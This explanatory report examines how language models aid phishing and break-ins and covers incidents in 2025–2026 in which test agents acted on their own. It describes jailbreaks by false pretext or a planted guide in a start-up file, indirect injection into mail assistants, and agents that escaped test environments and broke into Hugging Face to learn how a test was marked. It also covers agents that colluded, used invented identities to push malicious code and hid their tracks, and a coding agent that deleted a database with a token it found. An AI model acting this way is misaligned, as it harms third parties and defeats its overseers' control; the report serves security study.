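| Generic, by a model | not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, by a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Targeted, by models | 54% | 10.4% |
| Targeted, by models with human corrections | 56% | not tested |

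The two columns are hard to compare because one group had signed up for marketing emails and the other had just learned to expect phishing. The comparisons within the German trial are more useful. Generic emails did no better when a model wrote them, so fluent wording alone did not help the attacker. Tailoring the emails helped, but the human specialist got more than twice as many clicks per email as the models.

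Czybik and colleagues conclude that using language models to tailor emails almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because tailored emails went only to people with information about them online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any, who may behave differently. The team also sent generic emails to 600 people with information about them online. On average, about 7% of them clicked on the model-written version and 5% on the human-written one. Compared with the rates in this group, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. This comparison is also imperfect, because the generic emails were about a staff survey and a password reset, and the tailored ones were about other things.

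More information about the target did not make the emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for those with medium ones and 6.3% for those with long ones, barely above the rate for generic emails in the same group. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the specific details that make an email convincing. This may be a weakness of the models they used, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters and ran on a single graphics card. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side test. The results therefore probably underestimate what today's leading models could do.

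*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) supports the idea that specific details make phishing emails more convincing. Participants rated 35 emails that a model had written using public social media data, and the more personalised an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it (a rank correlation of −0.49, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The study measured ratings rather than clicks, and people may behave differently when examining emails for a study than when reading their own inbox.

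All of these were research demonstrations, although the German one used real employees who had not individually agreed to take part.

### From a click to a loss

The experiments measured only the chance that someone clicks a link in an email. A click shows that the person found the email believable enough to open the link, but most victims lose nothing unless they also enter a password on the page that opens and the attacker then gets past any second login step, uses the account and turns it into money. The attacker's expected income from one email is *p* × *q* × *m*, where *p* is the chance of a click, *q* is the chance that a click leads to a payment, and *m* is the size of the payment.

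Heiding and colleagues estimated the remaining values. They used industry figures to set *m*, the gain from each victim, at $136. They had no credible value for *q*, the share of people who click and then become victims, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, which were 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%. At the middle rate, an email written by the experts and one written by the model each earn about $1.70. But the expert spends 30 minutes on each email, and the automated attacker spends one. After subtracting the value of their time at the average Russian wage, the expert loses $2 an hour and the automated attacker makes $95.

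The profit in this calculation comes entirely from saved time, because the two emails deceive people equally often. The dollar amounts are much less certain. People who click on an advertisement may already want to buy, so how often they buy is a poor guide to how often phishing succeeds. The calculation also leaves out the work needed to turn a click into money. It makes ordinary phishing look less profitable than it is, because it assumes the attacker spends 15 minutes on every generic email, when one text can go to thousands of people.

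Click rates also depend heavily on the story used in an email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment by Goel, Williams and Dincelli, who sent eight kinds of fake phishing emails to 7,225 students without tailoring them to individuals or using a language model. A threat about course registration got clicks from 37.3% of recipients, nearly three times the average of 13.3%.

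### What happens outside experiments

Microsoft's figures on the effectiveness of AI-written phishing probably come from a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues on 101 volunteers at universities, not from Microsoft's customers. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* cites the company's 2025 Digital Defense Report for click rates of 54% for AI-written phishing and 12% for conventional phishing, with profits up to 50 times higher. All three numbers also appear in the 2024 experiment. In April 2026 Microsoft wrote of a "450% increase in click-through rates", which looks like the same result again, although going from 12% to 54% is an increase of 350%.

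Microsoft counted 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure does not show how many of them a language model wrote. Even the June payroll campaign, which Microsoft describes as automated, may have used only ordinary bulk-mailing software.

AI companies can see some of the misuse of their own models. Heiding and Lermen cite OpenAI's 2025 report that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, and similar interventions by Anthropic. Such reports are good evidence that criminals use chatbots, but they cover accounts and networks, not victims. They also exclude anyone who runs an open model on their own computer, as Czybik's team did.

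The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, so it omits victims who did not complain. For 2025, it identifies the complaints that mention AI.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | $216 million | $10 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3.05 billion | $30 million |
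| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.65 billion | $632 million |
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.88 billion | $893 million |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as executives or suppliers to redirect payments. AI appears in only 0.4% of phishing complaints but almost 5% of the losses. Most AI-related losses come from investment fraud, where the FBI says criminals use AI to carry on thousands of different conversations and to fake videos of celebrities.

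These shares are probably too low, because victims often cannot tell whether a model wrote to them. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related losses and total losses to investment fraud shows that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, but there would also be a gap if criminals had used AI in only a small share of the frauds. The phishing figures are also incomplete, since a case in which a stolen password leads to a fraudulent transfer may be recorded as another type of crime.

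The figures also show no clear trend. The AI label in the report's three-year comparison for people over 60 did not exist in 2023 or 2024. Phishing complaints from this age group rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints from people of all ages fell from about 300,000, the figure Heiding and colleagues cite for 2023, to 191,561. Changes in how people report phishing, or in how the FBI sorts complaints, may explain both changes better than AI does.

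It is hard to measure how much phishing is written by AI. The text does not reliably show whether a model wrote it, and researchers cannot check how accurate an AI-text detector is on real phishing without knowing who wrote each email. Any sample is also biased. A security company, for example, mostly sees the emails its filters catch, which may leave out the most convincing ones. The share also depends on whether it includes emails for which the attacker used a model only to research the target or to translate a message written by a person.

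### Chatbots sold to criminals

Some criminals pay for chatbots that do not refuse malicious requests, which a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues called "Mallas", short for malicious LLM applications. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found significant growth in the underground market for these services. They offer to write phishing emails, build scam websites and produce malicious code. Some pass the customer's request to an ordinary public model inside a jailbreak prompt. Others run a model that the seller has trained without the usual refusals, and these tend to cost more. The study covered WormGPT, DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and others, and Ryu and colleagues add FraudGPT and GhostGPT from separate reports.

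The market shows demand, but an attacker who only wants phishing emails hardly needs a criminal service. Such services probably sell mainly convenience. Heiding and Lermen tried 40 requests for scam messages on each of six leading models of 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least. The other four each complied with at least 70% of the requests of at least one kind, such as those that claimed to come from a university researcher. Meta AI wrote one of the emails for the older volunteers after a request that openly stated the goal of scamming people for money. Newer models may refuse more often, but the open models that Czybik's team used are free and cannot be withdrawn.

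### Cheaper attacks or more harm

Microsoft argues that criminals use AI to make phishing more effective as well as more frequent. If we set aside the recycled click rates, the strongest support for this is economic. Czybik and colleagues cite the security company Barracuda's finding that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If spear phishing was rare because tailoring the emails took too much work, models have largely removed that limit.

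In the German trial, the models' emails cost about three cents each, or about 30 cents per click. The specialist spent 11 hours and 40 minutes to get 24 clicks, which comes to about $2.70 per click even at the Russian wage used by Heiding and colleagues. An attacker with a model can therefore accept a lower success rate and send more emails. A single compromised account is often enough to get into an organisation.

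The opposing view is that criminals already had good emails. A model that writes well doesn't give them the servers they need to get past a second login step, or ways to turn stolen accounts into money. Barracuda's 66% may also reflect attackers who choose their targets carefully and follow up by hand, which a three-cent email to the whole staff does not reproduce.

Microsoft's action against Tycoon2FA in March 2026 offers some support for this view. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), phishing linked to the service fell by 92% from its earlier average. Its customers could still use chatbots, but they had lost the service's infrastructure. But the 92% figure covers only phishing tied to Tycoon2FA, and some customers may have moved to a competitor. Phishing also continued after the disruption, with 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second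 quarter.

It is well established that language models make phishing cheaper, and it would be surprising if attacks became this much cheaper without doing more harm. But the size of any increase in harm is unknown, and another experiment that counts clicks would not measure it. Records of confirmed break-ins would help more, provided investigators noted how the attackers researched and wrote the phishing emails they used.

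### When the assistant delivers the deception

An attacker can also use the victim's assistant to deceive them. An indirect injection could make the assistant add a false warning about a compromised account to its summary of the user's mail, and the user may trust that warning more than an email from a stranger. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report by Figueroa in which hidden text in an email triggered false security warnings in Gmail.

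As in other indirect injections, authorisation fails first, and here the integrity of the summary fails next. Authentication fails only if the user follows the warning and gives the attacker a password, after which the attack continues like ordinary phishing.

Attackers could also use an assistant that can send email to deliver their phishing messages. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) describes Morris-II, a research demonstration of a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that passed from one email assistant to the next and stole data along the way. A message from a colleague's real account does not have the suspicious address that gave away many of the emails in the 2024 experiment.

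A chatbot can also send someone to a fake site by mistake. Models make up web addresses much as they make up package names, so a user who asks where to log in to their bank may get an address that the bank does not own. If nobody owns it, an attacker can register it and put a copy of the bank's login page there. The answer lacks integrity, but no attacker has tampered with the model or its context, so a filter for injected instructions would not catch it.

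Phishing can also deceive AI agents that browse the web, as a fake DeBank site did with some models in Zscaler's tests. A deceived agent with access to its user's passwords could enter them on the fake page, giving them to the attacker without the user ever seeing the site. An attacker could also test the site on the same model beforehand, which is much harder to do with a particular human victim.

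## Have attackers used language models to carry out break-ins?

Attackers have used language models in real break-ins, and in several cases since 2025 a model has carried out most of the steps. They use models at three levels. At the first, a model gives advice or writes code, and a person carries out the attack. At the second, malware gets instructions from a model while running on the victim's computer. At the third, an agent carries out most of the break-in, and a person chooses the targets and approves the main steps.

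### Advice and code for a human attacker

Most attackers use models much as other people do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that attackers most often used them for research and troubleshooting. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tooling, such as writing malware. The share is probably lower among attackers in general, because these accounts had done enough to get banned.

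Attackers often get around a refusal by giving a different reason for their request. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that Gemini refused to give an attacker details of weaknesses in a hacked system, but helped once the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. Attackers can also reveal information about their operations when they ask for help. An Iranian state group gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

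In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop attack code for a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about). The code bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the code, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Those clues are stronger evidence that a model helped write the code than that it helped find the flaw. Google may have stopped the attack before anyone used the code.

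VoidLink shows how much a model can help a capable programmer. It is a large framework for controlling hacked Linux computers, especially cloud servers. Check Point Research at first credited it to developers highly skilled in several programming languages. Then the developer left working files exposed on a server, and Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded from them that a model had written almost all of the framework, probably under one person's direction.

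The developer gave a coding assistant called TRAE SOLO an outline design and a small existing codebase, and asked for a plan. The developer initially told the model not to write any code, perhaps to avoid a refusal. The resulting documents described more than 30 weeks of work by three teams, with coding rules and tests for each stage. The developer then had the model carry out the work stage by stage. The earliest plan is dated 27 November 2025, and by 4 December VoidLink was working and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

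There is strong evidence that a model wrote VoidLink. The code closely follows the rules in the plan, and when Check Point gave a model the same plan, the model began to produce similar code. But the developer supplied the starting design and probably knew the subject well, so the case does not show that a beginner could do the same. It is also evidence about how someone built a tool, and Check Point calls it "not a fully AI-orchestrated attack".

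### Malware that calls a model

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Russian state group APT28 used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in 2025, the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL was disguised as a program for generating images. Most malware contains the commands it will run, but PROMPTSTEAL contained requests in plain English, which it sent in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model hosted on the Hugging Face platform. The model returned commands to collect documents and details of the computer. PROMPTSTEAL ran them without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

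The table lists four such programs and how Google classed them in November 2025.

| Malware | What the model does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect files and system details | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches for more passwords and keys, using AI tools already on the victim's computer | Used in attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware to avoid detection | Experimental |
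| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |

The experimental programs were far from a working attack. PROMPTFLUX's author had disabled the function that would replace its code, and Google found that the program could not compromise a device.

PROMPTSTEAL requested commands from a model even though they were simple enough to write in advance. This made it depend on an internet connection and an account that someone else could close. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, which used Gemini. An open model is harder to cut off, because an attacker who loses access to one copy can run another. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's team was closely watching PROMPTSTEAL's reliance on an open model.

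PROMPTSPY, an Android program discovered by the security company ESET, leaves more decisions to the model. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe, and the malware makes the gesture. ESET found that the malware used these gestures to stop the phone from closing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes the author meant it to do much more, but infers this from the design, which allows the goal to be changed. Google found no copies in its app store.

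### The extortion and espionage cases of 2025

The first two well-known cases in which an agent did most of the work both involved Claude Code. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

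Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal get into networks, collected passwords and disguised malicious programs as ordinary ones. It then sorted the stolen records, used the victims' financial data to suggest a ransom and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal had listed preferred methods and target priorities in a file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session, and had falsely claimed there to be testing networks under official support contracts. Anthropic says that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, but that the criminal still directed the operation.

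People did less of the work in the second case, a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

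The group built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data by its value as intelligence. People chose the targets and had to approve three later steps: breaking in, using stolen passwords to reach further systems, and taking the data out.

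Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but does not explain how it measured this. In one of its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the working time was therefore about 3–5%, but it included the decisions to move from a scan to a break-in or a theft.

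The attackers misled Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Each small task also looked routine, since security testers do the same things with the owner's permission. But Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. So the attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

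### The victim's failure and the model's

The victims' security failed in the same order as in any other intrusion. As in phishing, an attacker with a stolen password gets past authentication and then authorisation, and breaches confidentiality by copying the data. In the espionage campaign, Claude also created a hidden account for later use, which compromised the integrity of the victim's system. The extortionist could have destroyed availability by encrypting files, as ransomware does, but threatened to publish the data instead.

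In these break-ins, the attacker was Claude's user, and Claude was following the attacker's instructions. The attacks did not require a flaw in the victims' own AI systems, and many victims may not have had any AI systems. In EchoLeak and Clinejection, by contrast, a stranger took control of someone else's assistant, and that assistant had to be fixed.

Claude was trained to refuse this work, but a false story got around that training. This failure is a jailbreak, and it is separate from the weakness that let the attacker into the victim's network. The network would still have been open to anyone with the stolen password if Anthropic had prevented the jailbreak, and fixing the network would not have stopped Claude from helping to attack someone else. An attacker who uses an open model without safety training does not need a jailbreak.

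### Is AI now a "live attack operator"?

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) said in July that AI had "crossed from development aid to live attack operator". The company's press release, *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), adds that AI now runs live intrusions with minimal human direction. The report's summary cites China-linked espionage and a breach of several Mexican government agencies.

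The evidence is better for the Mexican case, because investigators recovered records from the attacker's servers. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), one person broke into nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The breach affected tax records, patient files, the civil registry and electoral systems. The attacker typed 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and AI ran 5,317 commands in response. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to the agencies' computers.

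Claude had refused at first. The attacker then put a long guide to security testing into the same start-up file that the extortionist had used, and in later sessions Claude treated the guide as part of the project. After Claude gained full control of a civil registry server, it copied the password file and covered its tracks without being asked to do either.

These records support the word "operator" but not "minimal human direction". Claude did most of the hands-on work and took some steps unprompted, but the attacker gave about one instruction for every five commands, an average of 32 instructions per session. Some of the direction came from the models. The attacker had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analyse the stolen data and used its output to give Claude new tasks. Curtis Simpson of Gambit Security, quoted in Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*,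 said that the attacker learned from the AI's reports which internal systems to attack next and which passwords to use.

Check Point's digest also presents Bissa Scanner, a criminal platform that compromised more than 900 systems, as evidence that AI is now a component of attacks. By Check Point's own description, however, ordinary scanning software broke into the systems, and the criminals used Claude to understand and repair the scanner's code and to pick out the most valuable results. The case therefore belongs with those in which language models supplied advice and code.

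Check Point's claim is therefore true of some intrusions but misleading about attackers in general. Google had found only two months earlier that attackers still used models mostly for research and troubleshooting.

### Newer cases

Later reports contain more intrusions of the kind Check Point described. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) covers a case from Google's September report in which an attacker who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems combined a coding chatbot with written instructions for a team of agents. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and solved technical problems without an operator. The case therefore shows what agents can do after a break-in.

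Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included Russian and Chinese-speaking espionage groups, suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters, and a lone French-speaking activist who targeted European political organisations. The activist used stolen access keys for AI services for a month.

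The table compares the targets and known results of five operations.

| Operation | Targets | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, 2025 | About 30 | A handful of intrusions |
| Mexican government breach, 2025–26 | Not known | Nine agencies breached |
| Russian espionage, 2026 report | More than 20 | Email taken from at least eight organisations |
| Chinese-speaking espionage, 2026 report | About 50 | Data taken from an education company and a government agency; access to a retailer's systems |
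| French-speaking activist, 2026 | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

The amount of human control varied. One ShinyHunters affiliate used agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In the Russian operation, a person made each targeting decision, while agents ran commands on victims' networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In all of these operations, people made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results.

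More autonomy for the model did not always mean more damage. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. The report describes its cases as the most notable ones, so readers cannot infer from them how common such attacks are. None of the intrusions used Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes.

### How much AI adds

Anthropic's November 2025 report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that security companies usually publish so that other organisations can look for them in their own systems. According to Check Point Research, independent researchers disputed the report for that reason. Readers had to trust Anthropic on who the attackers were, how much Claude had done and how many break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic also stood to gain from the story, since it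 argued in the report that defenders need models like Claude.

That objection is weaker now. The Mexican records came from the attacker's servers, and Anthropic's September 2026 report includes internet addresses and other traces for several cases. CyberInsider says that Google's September report draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and on Google's monitoring of its own services. It is no longer reasonable to doubt that agents carry out large parts of real intrusions, though exact figures such as "80–90%" are still one company's estimate.

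The sceptics' second objection is that the techniques are ordinary. The 2025 espionage group relied overwhelmingly on free security-testing tools and appears to have failed to break into most of its targets. Anthropic agrees that the attacks in its 2026 report were familiar ones that relied on stolen passwords, phishing and outdated software. A company that had dealt with those weaknesses would have stopped many of these attacks, whether a person or a model carried them out.

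Anthropic and Check Point reply that the change is in speed and scale. An attacker who succeeds against one target in ten would get into three with time to try 30, but into 30 using the same methods if agents made it possible to try 300. One criminal in Anthropic's report found a method that worked against an AI company, then tried it on about 30 others in four days. A ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

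This reply is convincing about the cost of an attempt, but it does not show how much extra harm AI has caused. Skilled intruders could move quickly before they had agents, and none of these reports compares similar attackers with and without a model. Some of the evidence on speed is also indirect. Check Point cites a flaw in LMDeploy, a program for running models, that attackers exploited within 12 hours of its announcement. That speed is consistent with AI help but does not show that the attackers had any.

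The Russian operation gives a more specific reason to think speed matters. Security software often recognises malware by features of files that defenders have seen before, so a new detection rule used to force attackers to spend time rebuilding their tools. This group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, a capable attacker can now get around such rules faster than defenders can write them.

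## Can a model breach security when nobody is attacking?

A model can breach security without an attacker. In the break-ins described so far, a person chose the target, but in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. It is hard to class this case as either a research demonstration or an attack in the wild, because it began as research but had a real victim that had not agreed to take part. A model can also breach security without breaking in, as when a coding agent deletes a database using an access key it happened to find.

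### What the models did at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a particular software flaw and obtain a secret string as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident involved two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its safeguards on. The other, which did most of the work, was a research model that only a few staff used and that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

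The agents left their test environment and reached the internet. Each was supposed to work alone, but they also began leaving one another messages on an internal OpenAI system. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that used this message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, and spent six days at OpenAI examining its records.

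The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' access credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Early the next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of the company's own credentials. By that afternoon, agents could run commands on the servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They downloaded four private collections of source code and obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging.

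Hugging Face's forensic report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces its summary. Some of the actions were preparations on a computer outside Hugging Face that the agents used as a base. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggest they held problems and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test. The agents also read some technical records of searches.

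Authentication failed first, because Hugging Face's systems accepted the agents as the users whose credentials they had found. Authorisation failed when the servers ran the agents' commands, and confidentiality failed when the agents copied private data. Integrity also failed, with little lasting effect, when the agents altered one private code repository. They proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software, but it was never added. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

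In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, using exposed credentials. They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the remaining two.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the break-in through a combination of signals from its system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model. The company locked the agents out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, described an attack run entirely by AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose they were.

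On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about activity on OpenAI's own network led its staff to the ExploitGym test. Among the agents' files they found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already cancelled because the intruder had taken them. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It also said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the activity on its own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in by itself.

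OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, which they advised could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic made an internal service unavailable, and staff found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the method the agents had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

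Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack by sending its logs to leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim investigating a break-in from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

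The safeguards had therefore delayed the victim's response, while the agents ran without the filters that might have stopped them. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but does not consider the delay an argument against safeguards. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work, though this would not have helped a company OpenAI didn't know in the first hours of an attack.

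### What remains disputed

In late July, most of the public detail came from Hugging Face, the victim. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI's technical report and the independent investigation followed in August, and they differ on why the agents carried out the breach.

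Hugging Face and OpenAI concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the test was marked. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's own trials, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings without exploiting the intended flaw, but they believed that a marker would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings, without accessing Hugging Face's systems.

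The evidence on motive is fairly thin. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn about the marking and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully. Both accounts describe cheating, but they imply different ways to prevent it. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have been enough.

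There is better evidence that the agents could tell the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were already taking part. A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it thought this would be manipulating a real person. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

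It is also unclear how far the case applies to models in ordinary use. In later experiments that it calls preliminary, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its products can make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the test. OpenAI called the research model "pre-release" on 21 July, but said a week later that it had never intended to release it. The independent investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training.

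### The UK test that reached real developers

Two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, models in a British government test attacked people unconnected with it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. The institute had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. No model escaped from its test environment.

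Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Little can be inferred from these rates about how often such attacks would happen elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an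 isolated environment.

On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, so the project stayed intact, but only because people were careful. An agent had also left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since scanned about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour.

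The institute gives several causes. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had thought models with safety training did not need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the task made it seem impossible to complete without going beyond the test. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to complete the task.

When the institute published its report in August, it could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, and its early analysis gave mixed results. After the public challenge, the agent had also considered continuing under a new identity. This suggests that it was trying to avoid being caught, but it might have done the same if it had thought the maintainers were part of the exercise. The institute reported no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

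Anthropic responded that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about testing capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Anthropic had similar incidents in its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases, announced on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic later raised the count to four. In each case, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

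### A database deleted in nine seconds

An agent can do serious damage without breaking into anything. In April 2026, a coding agent in Cursor, an AI programming tool, came across an access token and used it to delete a company's database and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and stop it.

Authorisation failed first, because a request to work on code does not include permission to destroy the data. Availability failed next, and the backups gave no protection because the agent's token could delete them too. The agent was already working inside the company's systems, so it did not have to get past any defences against outsiders.

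### Disclosures caused by ordinary bugs

Other breaches of AI products have nothing to do with the model's behavior. In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in an open-source library that handled connections to a temporary data store. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could remain in the connection and go to the next person who used it. The bug may also have exposed some payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Any website that used the library in the same way could have had the same problem.

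In early 2026, a fault let Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential, even where a company had set a rule to block it from processing them. Microsoft said that nobody saw information they were not already entitled to see. If so, the fault did not disclose one employee's secrets to another. Authorisation still failed, because Copilot processed emails that the company had decided it should not.

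Engineers can fix bugs like these by correcting the code, without having to change the model's behavior. The damage is also limited to what the bug exposes. By contrast, the agents at Hugging Face looked for another route whenever one was closed, so fixing any single flaw might only have delayed them.

### Whose permission counted?

When nobody ordered an action, it helps to ask who had the authority to allow it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI set the task but could permit attacks only on its own test targets. Hugging Face's users, whose credentials had leaked, could have let someone into their accounts but not into the servers behind them. Only Hugging Face, which owned the servers, could have permitted the intrusion, and it had not done so.

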